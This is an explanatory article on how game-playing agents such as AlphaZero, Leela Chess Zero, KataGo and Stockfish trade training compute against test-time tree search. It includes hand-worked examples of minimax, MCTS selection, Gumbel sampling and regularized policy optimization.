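# Trading training compute for test-time search in game-playing and planning agents

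## Search, training and the meaning of argmax

A program that plays a board game such as chess or Go can get stronger in two ways. Its developers can train its neural network for longer before any game starts, after which the network's weights stay fixed. The program can also search more during the game. Before each move, it works through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and picks its move by those scores. More search alone can make a large difference. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network with frozen weights scored 0.318 against a fixed opponent when it ran 200 simulated lines of play per move, and 0.748 when it ran 1,600 (1 would mean winning every game, and a draw counts half).

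### Game trees and minimax

The current position and all those that can follow from it form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions at the bottom are the leaves. Suppose each leaf has a score for how good it is for the player to move at the root. That player prefers high scores and the opponent prefers low ones, so a program can work up from the leaves, taking the maximum where the player chooses and the minimum where the opponent does. This method is called minimax, and *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) laid out how a computer could use it.

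*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives a tree small enough to work through by hand. The player has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The leaves are worth 6, 1 and 2 after A; 3, 4 and 2 after B; and 1, 6 and 5 after C. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. The player therefore chooses B, and the whole position is worth 2. The best leaves, the two 6s, are under A and C, and the player can reach them only if the opponent blunders.

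If the tree extends to finished games, its leaves take only three values, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Working backwards gives every position one of those values too, and perfect play means never choosing a move that lowers it. There is often no single best move, because several moves can share the top value. For example, a mate in one and a move into a narrowly won endgame both count as +1. Shannon joked that two players of unlimited intellect would look over the pieces, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

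No one can run this procedure on chess. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves a side, which makes some 10^120 lines of play; a machine that checked one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper on DeepMind's program AlphaGo, put the figures at 35 legal moves and 80 turns for chess, and 250 legal moves and 150 turns for Go. That comes to roughly 10^124 and 10^360 lines. (The number of distinct positions is much smaller, because different move orders reach the same position: Plaat gives about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go.)

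Once a program has proved that a branch cannot change the answer, it can skip the rest of that branch. In the best case, it checks only about the square root of the number of leaves, such as 1,000 out of 1,000,000. For a tree with 10^124 leaves, it would still have to check about 10^62, which is far too many.

### Value estimates and priors

So a practical program has to cut the tree in both depth and breadth. It reduces depth by stopping early and replacing everything below that point with a value estimate, a guess at how the position will turn out. It reduces breadth with a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, so that most of the search goes to the likely moves. Here, "prior" means the probabilities the trained network outputs before any search.

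Shannon wrote his value estimate by hand. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1; each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. He offered the formula as an illustration and called the smaller coefficients rough guesses. He also saw the case for considering fewer moves. The Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* contrasts his "Type A" strategy, which searches every move to a fixed depth, with his "Type B" strategy, which uses chess knowledge to follow promising lines further. AlphaGo learned both position evaluation and move selection from data. Its policy network trained on 30 million positions from games between people and then predicted the expert's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. Its value network trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

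Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. As Plaat recounts, it scored them with hand-designed features whose weights its developers had tuned on master games. This approach did not work in Go, because nobody could write an evaluation that was both good and fast. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a 2006 method that grows the tree one simulated line at a time, helped considerably. AlphaGo combined MCTS with learned networks and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and beat an earlier champion-beating version 100–0, according to DeepMind (2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to chess under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero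 searched 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. The conventional and AlphaZero traditions have since largely merged. Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with neural networks in version 16.1 (2024), and Stockfish 18 (2026) can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. For Stockfish 19 (2026), the developers trained the network on positions rescored by Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

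### Two kinds of compute

Train-time compute is the computation used once to set the network's weights. Test-time compute is the computation used for each later decision, and in these programs most of it is search. To train AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate self-play games and another 64 to update the network. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four such processors and had one minute per move.

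Train-time and test-time compute differ in when the computation happens, so search can count as either. AlphaZero also searched before every move of its training games, and the network learned to imitate the move probabilities that this train-time search produced. The moves the network favors without search therefore partly reflect earlier search, which matters when comparing them with moves chosen by search at test time.

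*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and test-time search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training let an agent keep its strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, so an agent that had needed a tree of 300 positions per move needed only about 20. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that the two traded so evenly. His explanation was that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

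### Argmax, KL divergence and Elo

Argmax is the rule of taking the option with the highest score, written $\arg\max_a f(a)$, where $f(a)$ is the score of option $a$. The size of the lead doesn't matter, and neither does the prior unless it is part of the score. If one move scores 0.51 and another 0.50, argmax plays the first every time, even if the prior gives the first a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.9. An agent that sampled from the prior would usually play the second.

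The contents of the score therefore matter a lot. During its search, AlphaGo takes an argmax over a move's estimated value plus a bonus proportional to its prior, which can favour a different move from an argmax over value alone. Not every agent uses argmax for its final choice. After searching, AlphaZero can either play the move it explored most or sample a move in proportion to how much it explored each one.

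KL divergence measures how far the resulting behaviour lies from the prior. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent plays move $a$ after searching, and $Q(a)$ is the prior probability of that move, then

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The sum is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. When search always picks the same move $a$, the sum reduces to $\ln(1/Q(a))$, which is 0.43 nats for a move with prior 0.65 and 3.0 nats for a move with prior 0.05. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ makes the sum infinite in this case, because the prior gives some probability to moves that the searching agent never plays.

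Elo measures relative strength. The expected score of a player rated $d$ points above the opponent is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time. By this formula, the chess network from the start of this section is about 320 points stronger with 1,600 simulations than with 200 simulations, a gain of a little over 100 points per doubling of the search. That gain is against one opponent and may not hold against others. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, and Jones notes that the ratings would be useless for rock-paper-scissors. The many draws in high-level chess also compress the scale.

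### Three ways for a move to be extreme

A searched move can be extreme by being *unusual*, meaning far from what the trained policy or a person would play. This is the easy sense to measure, because the policy assigns each move a prior probability. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, later looked through its data and wrote that the data indicated a human player would hardly consider the move.

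A move can also be *near-perfect*, close to what an unlimited minimax search would choose. Measuring this takes a reference player that makes no mistakes, and such players exist only for small games. On Hex boards up to 9×9 a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones could fix perfect play at zero Elo and rate every agent by its distance below that. Full-size Go has no such reference, and AlphaGo's win does not settle whether move 37 was the best move on the board. (In poker and other games with hidden information, perfect play means an equilibrium, a pair of often randomised strategies from which neither player gains by deviating, and exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to its best reply, measures the shortfall.)

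Or a move can be *overrated*, and come out on top only because the value estimate is wrong about it.

Plaat's small tree is enough to distinguish the three. In his code every position also has a second number, a stand-in for a material count like Shannon's. At the leaves, this number is 7, 3 and 4 after A; 2, 9 and 4 after B; and 3, 7 and 1 after C. Here the original leaf values serve as the truth and the material count as the agent's estimate of it. Minimax on the estimates now makes A worth 3, B worth 2 and C worth 1. The priors in the table are invented.

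| Move | Prior | KL divergence if always played (nats) | True value | Estimate after searching two moves deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.43 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |

A is the argmax of the search only because the material count overrates it. B is the perfect move and the one the agent would have played most often without searching. C is by far the most unusual move and has no other merit. A shallower search would have done better here, because the positions directly after A, B and C have material counts of 2, 7 and 1, so looking one move ahead picks B.

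Changing the priors while keeping the same values changes which move is surprising. If B had the prior of 0.05 and C had 0.65, the surprising move would be the perfect one, and only a good evaluation would find it. If A had the 0.05 instead, the surprising move would be the blunder. In both cases, someone who knows only the priors and the estimates sees an unlikely move with a high score, and needs an independent check on the true values to tell the two cases apart.

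Shannon had already noticed how a move comes to be overrated in real chess. Suppose White's queen captures Black's queen and the search stops just before Black recaptures. The formula puts White nine points ahead, an advantage that disappears one move later. A search that always stops at a fixed depth will cut off some exchanges at such a moment, and argmax will favour those lines. Shannon's remedy was to apply the formula only in quiet positions, and the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played still used a special search to resolve captures before evaluating a position. Evaluations of quiet positions can also be wrong. Plaat notes that repeated maximising tends to amplify errors in the estimates, so a deeper search can in principle give worse answers, as it does in the table, but he adds that this does not happen often in practice.

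## How AlphaZero's tree search chooses a move

AlphaZero's search values a position by averaging the evaluations from the simulations that pass through it. Minimax uses only the value of the best continuation, so one bad estimate at a leaf can decide the move at the root. AlphaZero spends most of its simulations on moves that the network already rates as likely. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest description of the algorithm, which AlphaZero takes almost unchanged from AlphaGo Zero.

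### One simulation

The program keeps a tree of positions. For each move $a$ from a position $x$ in the tree, it stores the prior $P(a|x)$, the number of simulations $n(a)$ that have gone through the move, and $Q(x,a)$, the average value those simulations returned. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, from the perspective of the player making the move.

A simulation starts at the root and works its way down. At each position it follows the move with the highest

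$$Q(x,a) + c\,P(a|x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of visits to the position, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search visits the move. The bonus slowly grows while the search visits other moves, because $N$ rises and $n(a)$ does not change. The same rule applies at the opponent's positions, with the values seen from the opponent's side, so a simulation follows good moves for both players. This step is called *selection*.

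Selection ends at a leaf, a position the tree doesn't contain yet. The network runs once on the leaf and outputs a prior for every legal move, plus a value estimate $v$. The program adds the leaf to the tree (*expansion*) and gives each of its moves $n = 0$ and $Q = 0$. The original AlphaGo also played fast random games from the leaf to the end and mixed in the results, but AlphaGo Zero dropped these games and relies on the network for *evaluation*. If the game is over at the leaf, the rules determine the value.

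In the last step, *backup*, the program retraces its path to the root. For every move on the path, it adds one to $n(a)$ and sets the move's $Q$ to the mean of all the values returned through it. The value changes sign at each level because the players alternate turns and one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Eight simulations by hand

This example uses a position with three legal moves, D, E and F, whose priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and sets $c = 1$. The position and the values in the sixth column are invented. The network has already evaluated the root once, and $N$ includes that visit, so $N = 1$ when the first simulation starts. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) also writes AlphaZero's rule with one added to the sum of the visits. Without the added one, all three moves would tie at zero on the first simulation.

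| Simulation | Score of D | Score of E | Score of F | Move followed | Value returned | That move afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | D | +0.10 | 1 visit, average +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | D | −0.10 | 2 visits, average 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.17 | E | +0.30 | 1 visit, average +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | E | +0.40 | 2 visits, average +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.22 | E | +0.20 | 3 visits, average +0.30 |
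| 6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 | D | −0.15 | 3 visits, average −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | E | +0.30 | 4 visits, average +0.30 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | E | +0.30 | 5 visits, average +0.30 |

On the first simulation only the priors matter, and the search selects D. The second simulation goes through D again, but one move deeper, where a strong reply by the opponent brings D's average down to zero. D's bonus now has a 3 in its denominator while E's still has a 1, so the search visits E for the first time. E's value of +0.30 keeps its score highest for the next two simulations. By the sixth, D's bonus has grown enough to put its score ahead of E's, 0.49 to 0.48, but the visit returns a poor value. After eight simulations E has five visits, D has three and F has none. If D and E kept these averages, F would get its first visit on the seventeenth simulation.

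The table counts an unvisited move as worth 0, halfway between a win and a loss, as the AlphaGo Zero paper appears to do. AlphaZero seems to have counted it as a loss. Danihelka and colleagues put AlphaZero's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and still count an unvisited move as 0, which on that scale is a certain loss. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) also suggests this, since the program's setting for playing "like AlphaZero" gives unvisited moves a fixed value, −1 by default. If the table used −1 instead of 0 and everything else stayed the same, all eight simulations would go through D, and the search would just confirm the network's first choice. It would take until about the fourteenth simulation to try E.

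Averaging also has a drawback. If the opponent has one reply that refutes D, minimax lowers D's value as soon as it finds the reply, while AlphaZero's average falls only gradually, as more of the later visits go through that reply. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero preprint that averaging is still worthwhile for a program with a neural network. A network makes occasional large errors, and these tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas minimax carries the biggest error straight to the root.

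### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, the program turns the root's visit counts into probabilities,

$$\pi(a) = \frac{n(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n(b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are the plain visit shares, 0.375 for D and 0.625 for E in the example. At $\tau = 0.5$ they are 0.26 and 0.74. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the program always plays the most-visited move. After the move, the position it leads to becomes the new root and keeps its part of the tree, so the next search doesn't start from nothing.

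The most-visited move doesn't always have the highest value. After the third simulation in the table, D has two visits and an average of zero, while E has one visit and an average of +0.30. Choosing by visits, the program would play D. This rule protects it from a single lucky estimate, because a move can't collect many visits unless its value stays competitive over repeated simulations. But Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the rule also makes the search slow to favor a newly discovered good move. They show that the visit shares approximate the solution of an optimization problem that penalizes moving away from the prior, and they get better play at small search budgets by computing that solution directly.

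Without some randomness in move choice, the program would play much the same game over and over in self-play training. AlphaGo Zero therefore set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and near zero after that. AlphaZero sampled moves in proportion to their visit counts during training and played the most-visited move in evaluation.

During training, AlphaZero also adds noise to the priors at the root. Each prior $p_a$ becomes $0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$, where the $\eta_a$ are random probabilities that sum to one, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter controls how concentrated the noise is, and a small parameter puts most of the noise on a few moves. AlphaZero set it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, using smaller numbers for games with more legal moves. If all the noise landed on F in the example, F's prior would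 rise from 0.1 to 0.325, and the search would visit F on the second simulation instead of the seventeenth. If F is bad, the values still steer the search away from it.

At each step down the tree in a simulation, AlphaZero picks the move with the highest score, and after the search in match play, it plays the most visited move. The exploration bonus in the score spreads visits over several moves, whereas choosing by value alone would stick with the current leader. A nonzero temperature softens the final choice by sometimes selecting a less-visited move. During backup, AlphaZero averages values where minimax would take the maximum or minimum. Noise at the root changes the scores, but the search still picks the move with the highest one.

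Engines don't always play the most-visited move in matches either. To reproduce AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8, the Leela Chess Zero project recommends a temperature of 10 up to move 16, but only among moves evaluated within one percentage point of the best. A temperature of 10 makes the choice between those moves nearly even (five visits against three would give 51% to 49%), so the evaluation limit is mainly what keeps weak moves from being played. In the example, D would be excluded because its average is far below E's.

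### Storing search in the weights

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, and the program learns by playing itself. At every move it runs a search, samples a move from the visit shares $\pi$, and stores the position together with $\pi$. When the game ends, it adds the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player who was to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

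$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the visit shares, and is smallest when the two are equal. The third is a small penalty on large weights, to stop the network from memorizing its training data. (AlphaGo Zero set $k$ to 0.0001.)

In the worked example, the network's prior probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search produced visit shares of 0.375, 0.625 and 0. The second term is 0.94, and its minimum for these visit shares is 0.66. The gap of 0.28 nats is the KL divergence of the search's choices from the prior, the measure from the previous section. This divergence shrinks during training as the prior moves toward the visit shares. Training one model to reproduce the output of a slower process is called distillation.

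This is why training compute and search compute can replace each other. If training made the network's output match the visit shares in this position, E would be its top choice without any search, whereas the old weights needed five simulations to put E ahead. A test-time search with the new weights could then spend its simulations on the lines that follow E and find things that the first search had too few simulations to find. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, where ten times the training replaced most of the search.

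Training can replace search only up to a point, because a network must fit every position with a fixed number of weights. It learns an approximation of what the searches found, and even AlphaGo Zero's finished network was much weaker without search.

Researchers describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between policy improvement and policy evaluation. In policy improvement, the search turns the network's move probabilities into better ones. In policy evaluation, the results of games played with those better probabilities show what each position is worth under stronger play. The network learns to predict both the better probabilities and the results, and the next round of search uses the updated network. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Anthony, Tian and Barber used a similar loop for Hex in 2017. Anthony's group called it expert iteration, with the search as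 the expert and the network as its apprentice.

The network needs to guide the search as well as learn from it. Silver and colleagues contrast AlphaGo Zero with an earlier project on Atari games, in which a network also learned to imitate tree search. That search never used the network, so it never got stronger, and the network had nothing better to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, using 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights. It ran 800 simulations per training move and played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. In matches, where it had a minute per move, it could examine nearly 5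 million positions before each move, about 6,000 times the number of simulations it ran for a training move.

### When a small search makes things worse

The loop works only if the search's probabilities are better than the network's, and with few simulations they may not be. Danihelka and colleagues give an example in which three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who samples from the network scores 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most likely moves and plays the better one always scores 0, even if it evaluates both correctly, because both are worth 0. Training the network on the search's output would then push the good move's probability even lower.

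AlphaZero adds noise at the root of its search tree, which gives a move that the policy network rates as unlikely a chance of a visit but doesn't guarantee that the search will improve the policy. Danihelka and colleagues note that adding noise to an optimal policy can only make it worse.

Their alternative picks the candidate moves at random, in a particular way. For each move the program draws a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and adds it to $\ln P(a)$, the logarithm of the prior. The move with the highest sum is then an exact random sample from the prior. Taking the $m$ highest sums gives $m$ different moves, sampled without replacement. The search evaluates these candidates and plays the one with the highest

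$$g(a) + \ln P(a) + \sigma(q(a)),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value that the search found and $\sigma$ is any increasing function. The same random numbers appear in both steps, and the guarantee depends on this.

To see why, call the move with the highest $g + \ln P$ move $b$. The network would have played $b$ on this draw, and $b$ is always among the candidates. Suppose the search picks another move $a$. Move $a$ scored lower than $b$ before the values were added and higher afterwards, so $\sigma(q(a))$ must be larger than $\sigma(q(b))$, and $a$ must be the better move. The search therefore plays either the network's move or a better one on every draw, so on average it does at least as well as the network.

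In the counterexample, two candidates drawn this way include the third move about 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ is steep enough that the values determine the choice, the average score rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

The proof assumes that the values are correct. If the search overrates a move, it is guaranteed only to pick a move with a higher *estimated* value, which may not be a better move.

When there are more simulations than candidate moves, Danihelka and colleagues divide them using a knockout scheme called Sequential Halving. A search with 200 simulations and 16 candidates has four rounds of about 50 simulations. In each round, the search visits every remaining move the same number of times, then eliminates the worse half. Below the root, the basic version keeps AlphaZero's selection formula.

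One choice of $\sigma$ multiplies the value by 50 plus the visit count of the most-visited move. If that move has 50 visits, a lead of 0.02 in value adds 2 to a move's score. This outweighs the difference of 1.8 between the natural logarithms of a prior of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1. The more the program searches, the closer it comes to always choosing the move with the highest value. In tests of different multipliers on the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters, the program neglected the prior and scored worse when the multiplier was too large.

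The Gumbel version also changes the network's training target. In the worked example, AlphaZero's visit shares gave move F a target of 0, even though the search had never visited it. The Gumbel version assigns unvisited moves the average value of the network's own policy, and raises or lowers a visited move's probability according to how its value compares with that average. An unvisited move therefore keeps roughly the probability the network gave it.

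Danihelka and colleagues ran most of their tests on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of its game. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations per move in their evaluation games. With 400 simulations on full-size Go, the Gumbel version matched or slightly beat the original, and in chess the Gumbel version of AlphaZero performed about as well as the original. The benefit is mostly at small budgets, as the theory would suggest, because with hundreds of simulations and a few dozen plausible moves, AlphaZero's search seldom misses an important move.

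### What current engines do differently

Of today's top chess engines, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is the closest to AlphaZero. According to its *Alphazero Primer*, Lc0 still uses AlphaZero's selection formula, but its network is now a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest way to convert these to a single number for the search is $Q = W - L$, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A certain draw and a volatile position in which each side is equally likely to win then both score 0.

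Since 2025 Leela Chess Zero has come with several search algorithms. Its release notes, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, list the "classic" search as the default and a newer one called dag-preview, named for the directed acyclic graph, as an option. In a tree, a position that two move orders can reach appears twice and the search evaluates each copy separately, while a graph can merge the copies and pool their visits. In April 2026 the developers expected to drop "preview" from the name but hadn't decided whether to make it the default, according to a status update that Jung (2026) reposted in *Lc0 Status Update*. The same update reports that the team put its BT4 network back into self-play training in several ways, but every attempt only got back to the strength the network already had. These few experiments don't show that self-play has reached its limit, but more rounds of training clearly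 don't bring automatic gains.

KataGo, an open-source Go program in the AlphaZero tradition, also uses graph search. When the search shows that the network's evaluation of a position was wrong, KataGo adjusts its estimates for other positions with a similar local pattern. According to its 2025 release notes, when a user analysing a game steps back to an earlier position, KataGo is now far more likely to see a tactic it has already found deeper in the variation. Since version 1.16.0, its self-play data also record the predicted win rate and score after each move that the search tried. Visit shares record only where the search went, so these values could let the network learn more from each search, although no network used them at that release. KataGo's training loop is still running, and in April 2026 the project began using a large new network from outside contributors for self-play.

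Stockfish never adopted this kind of search. It uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches once it has proved they can't affect the result, and it gets its value estimates from a small, fast network. It has no policy network to supply priors. In the version that AlphaZero played, hand-written rules decided which moves to examine first and which lines to search more or less deeply. Stockfish 18 uses a feature called Correction History, which adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search, much as KataGo does. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, that version gains up to 44 Elo over version 18, and Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships.

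That success weakens the AlphaZero preprint's case for averaging. Stockfish is now at the top of the field using a neural network with minimax, the combination that was supposed to carry the network's worst errors to the root. Better networks, corrections during the search and speed may all help to limit those errors. Stockfish also benefits indirectly from AlphaZero-style search. Its developers trained version 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Lc0, whose own networks learned from tree search, so Stockfish's weights now contain some of what that search found.

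## How far search departs from the network's first choice

Grill and colleagues found that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution to an optimization problem, which balances the search's value estimates against a penalty for departing from the network's prior. The penalty weakens as the search gets longer, so the search shifts from the prior towards the move it values most.

### The penalty inside the selection formula

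Let $p(a)$ be the prior of move $a$, $q(a)$ the average value the search has found for it, and $y(a)$ the probability that a policy gives it. For a position with $|A|$ legal moves and $N$ simulations, the problem is to find the policy $y$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

Here $c$ is the constant from AlphaZero's selection formula, and $\mathrm{KL}(p,y) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$.

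The link to the search takes a few lines of algebra. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move, so that a move's visit share is $\hat y(a) = (1+n(a))/(|A|+N)$. The selection score then becomes

$$q(a) + \lambda_N\,\frac{p(a)}{\hat y(a)}.$$

This is also the rate at which the objective rises when move $a$ gets a little more probability, so each simulation goes to the move where added probability raises the objective fastest. Search never selects a move whose share already exceeds its share in the exact solution.

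At the solution, shifting probability from one move to another no longer helps, so all the slopes are equal. If $\alpha$ is the common slope, then

$$y(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{p(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. It always lies above the highest value, by at most $\lambda_N$. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the solution as the policy that gives every move the same selection score, which is what a long search approaches anyway.

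For large $N$, $\lambda_N$ is about $c/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the prior's weight takes four times as many simulations. With three legal moves and $c = 1.25$, $\lambda_N$ is 0.044 after 800 simulations, 0.0125 after 10,000 and 0.00125 after a million. It never reaches zero, and neither does the probability of any move with a positive prior, because the penalty for a policy that gives such a move zero probability is infinite. In a long search, a move worse than the best one by a gap $g$ keeps a share of about $\lambda_N\,p(a)/g$. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. The search never stops playing the worse machine, and that machine's share of the plays shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

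Visits concentrate entirely on the move with the highest search value only as the search budget grows without limit. With a finite budget, the most-visited move is the one with the largest $p(a)/(\alpha - q(a))$, so a high prior $p(a)$ can still make up for a lower value $q(a)$.

### When the visit shares follow the formula

If the exact solution does not change during the search, each move's visit share is guaranteed to be within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of it, where $|A|$ is the number of possible moves and $N$ is the number of simulations. With 800 simulations, this bound is 0.0025 for three moves. For the 362 possible moves on a full-size Go board it is 0.31, which is too loose to constrain any one move's share much.

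In a real search the solution keeps changing, because $\lambda_N$ shrinks with every simulation and the values change as results come in. An unvisited move has only an assumed value, which in Grill and colleagues' implementation is the lowest value found anywhere in the tree.

With few simulations, the visit shares are also coarse, because 5 visits can produce only a handful of different policies. Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution when choosing moves, guiding the search and training the network. They used a scaled-down version of MuZero on the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, the exact version learned faster and ended with a much higher score. The two versions performed comparably at about 24 simulations.

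Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training targets. At 50 simulations the remaining gain came mostly from using the exact solution inside the search, possibly because positions deep in the tree get few visits even when the root gets many. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the two versions had close final scores on three, and the exact version did clearly better on the other (644 against 533). These results are medians or averages over a few training runs, but Grill and colleagues tuned the settings for the original version, which should if anything have favoured it.

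### A good move with a tiny prior

An invented position with three legal moves, R, S and T, shows how much the assumption about values matters. Values run from 0 for a guaranteed loss to 1 for a guaranteed win.

| Move | Prior | True value |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.0999 | 0.52 |
| T | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

Move T is the best by a wide margin, but the network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose $c = 1.25$, a visit to a move always returns its true value, and the search values unvisited moves at 0.50.

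If the search knew all three values from the start, the formula would favour T quickly. At $N = 800$, $\lambda_N$ is 0.0440 and the solution for $\alpha$ is just above 0.60. R gets $0.0440 \times 0.90/0.10$, or about 40%, S gets about 5%, and T gets the remaining 55%.

The real search doesn't evaluate T until it visits T. After 800 simulations, R and S both have a selection score of about 0.547, while T's score is $0.50 + 1.25 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{800}$, or 0.5035. The next table compares T's share in the formula with the visit shares of the real search.

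| Simulations | T's share with all values known | R, real search | S, real search | T, real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| 800 | 55% | 84% | 16% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 28,400 | 92% | 32% | 68% | 0 |
| 50,000 | 94% | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| 640,000 | 98% | 1% | 3% | 96% |

The search first tries T after about 28,400 simulations. T's value of 0.60 then puts its score far above the others, so every simulation goes to T until $N$ reaches about 640,000. T overtakes S as the most-visited move after about 48,000 simulations.

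This doesn't contradict the theorem. Before the first visit, the search's own value for T is 0.50, and with that value the formula also gives T a share near zero. The exact solution jumps at the first visit, and the visit shares take a long time to catch up with it.

In match play, the program always plays the most-visited move, so its distance from the prior increases in jumps. It plays R up to about 10,000 simulations, which is 0.1 nats from the prior. It then plays S, at 2.3 nats, until about 48,000 simulations, when it switches to T, at 9.2 nats.

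The search never examines a move whose prior is too low for the number of simulations. At 800 simulations, a move like T would need a prior of at least 0.0013 to get a single visit. If the leading moves' values exceed the value assumed for an unvisited move by a fixed amount, a move with a prior ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many simulations to get its first visit. The same limit applies at every position further down the tree, but those positions get fewer simulations, so an unlikely move is harder to find when it is the third or fourth move of a line.

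The threshold depends heavily on the value assumed for unvisited moves. If the search counted them as certain losses, as AlphaZero seems to have done, it would first visit T after about 17 million simulations. AlphaZero searched nearly 5 million positions per move in its matches, so it would have stopped well before that.

### Changing the anchor

Frankston and Howard's program, RMCTS, removes the fixed threshold by assigning simulations at random in proportion to the prior. In the example, about 8% of searches with 800 simulations would give T one simulation, and the rest would give it none. Because RMCTS computes its policy from the exact formula, that one simulation would give T about 55% of the probability. But one overoptimistic estimate would have the same effect, which AlphaZero guards against by choosing moves by visit count.

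RMCTS also applies the formula at every position in the tree, not only at the root. Frankston and Howard give a one-player example in which going left earns 1 and going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. The network gives both moves equal probability at each choice. With 1,003 simulations, the formula puts 99.6% on the 2 at the second choice, so the right-hand branch is worth about 1.98 and the program goes right with probability 98.4%. If the program averaged over the prior instead, it would value that branch at −0.5 and go left. Values computed with the formula are close to the maximum, which is what minimax uses.

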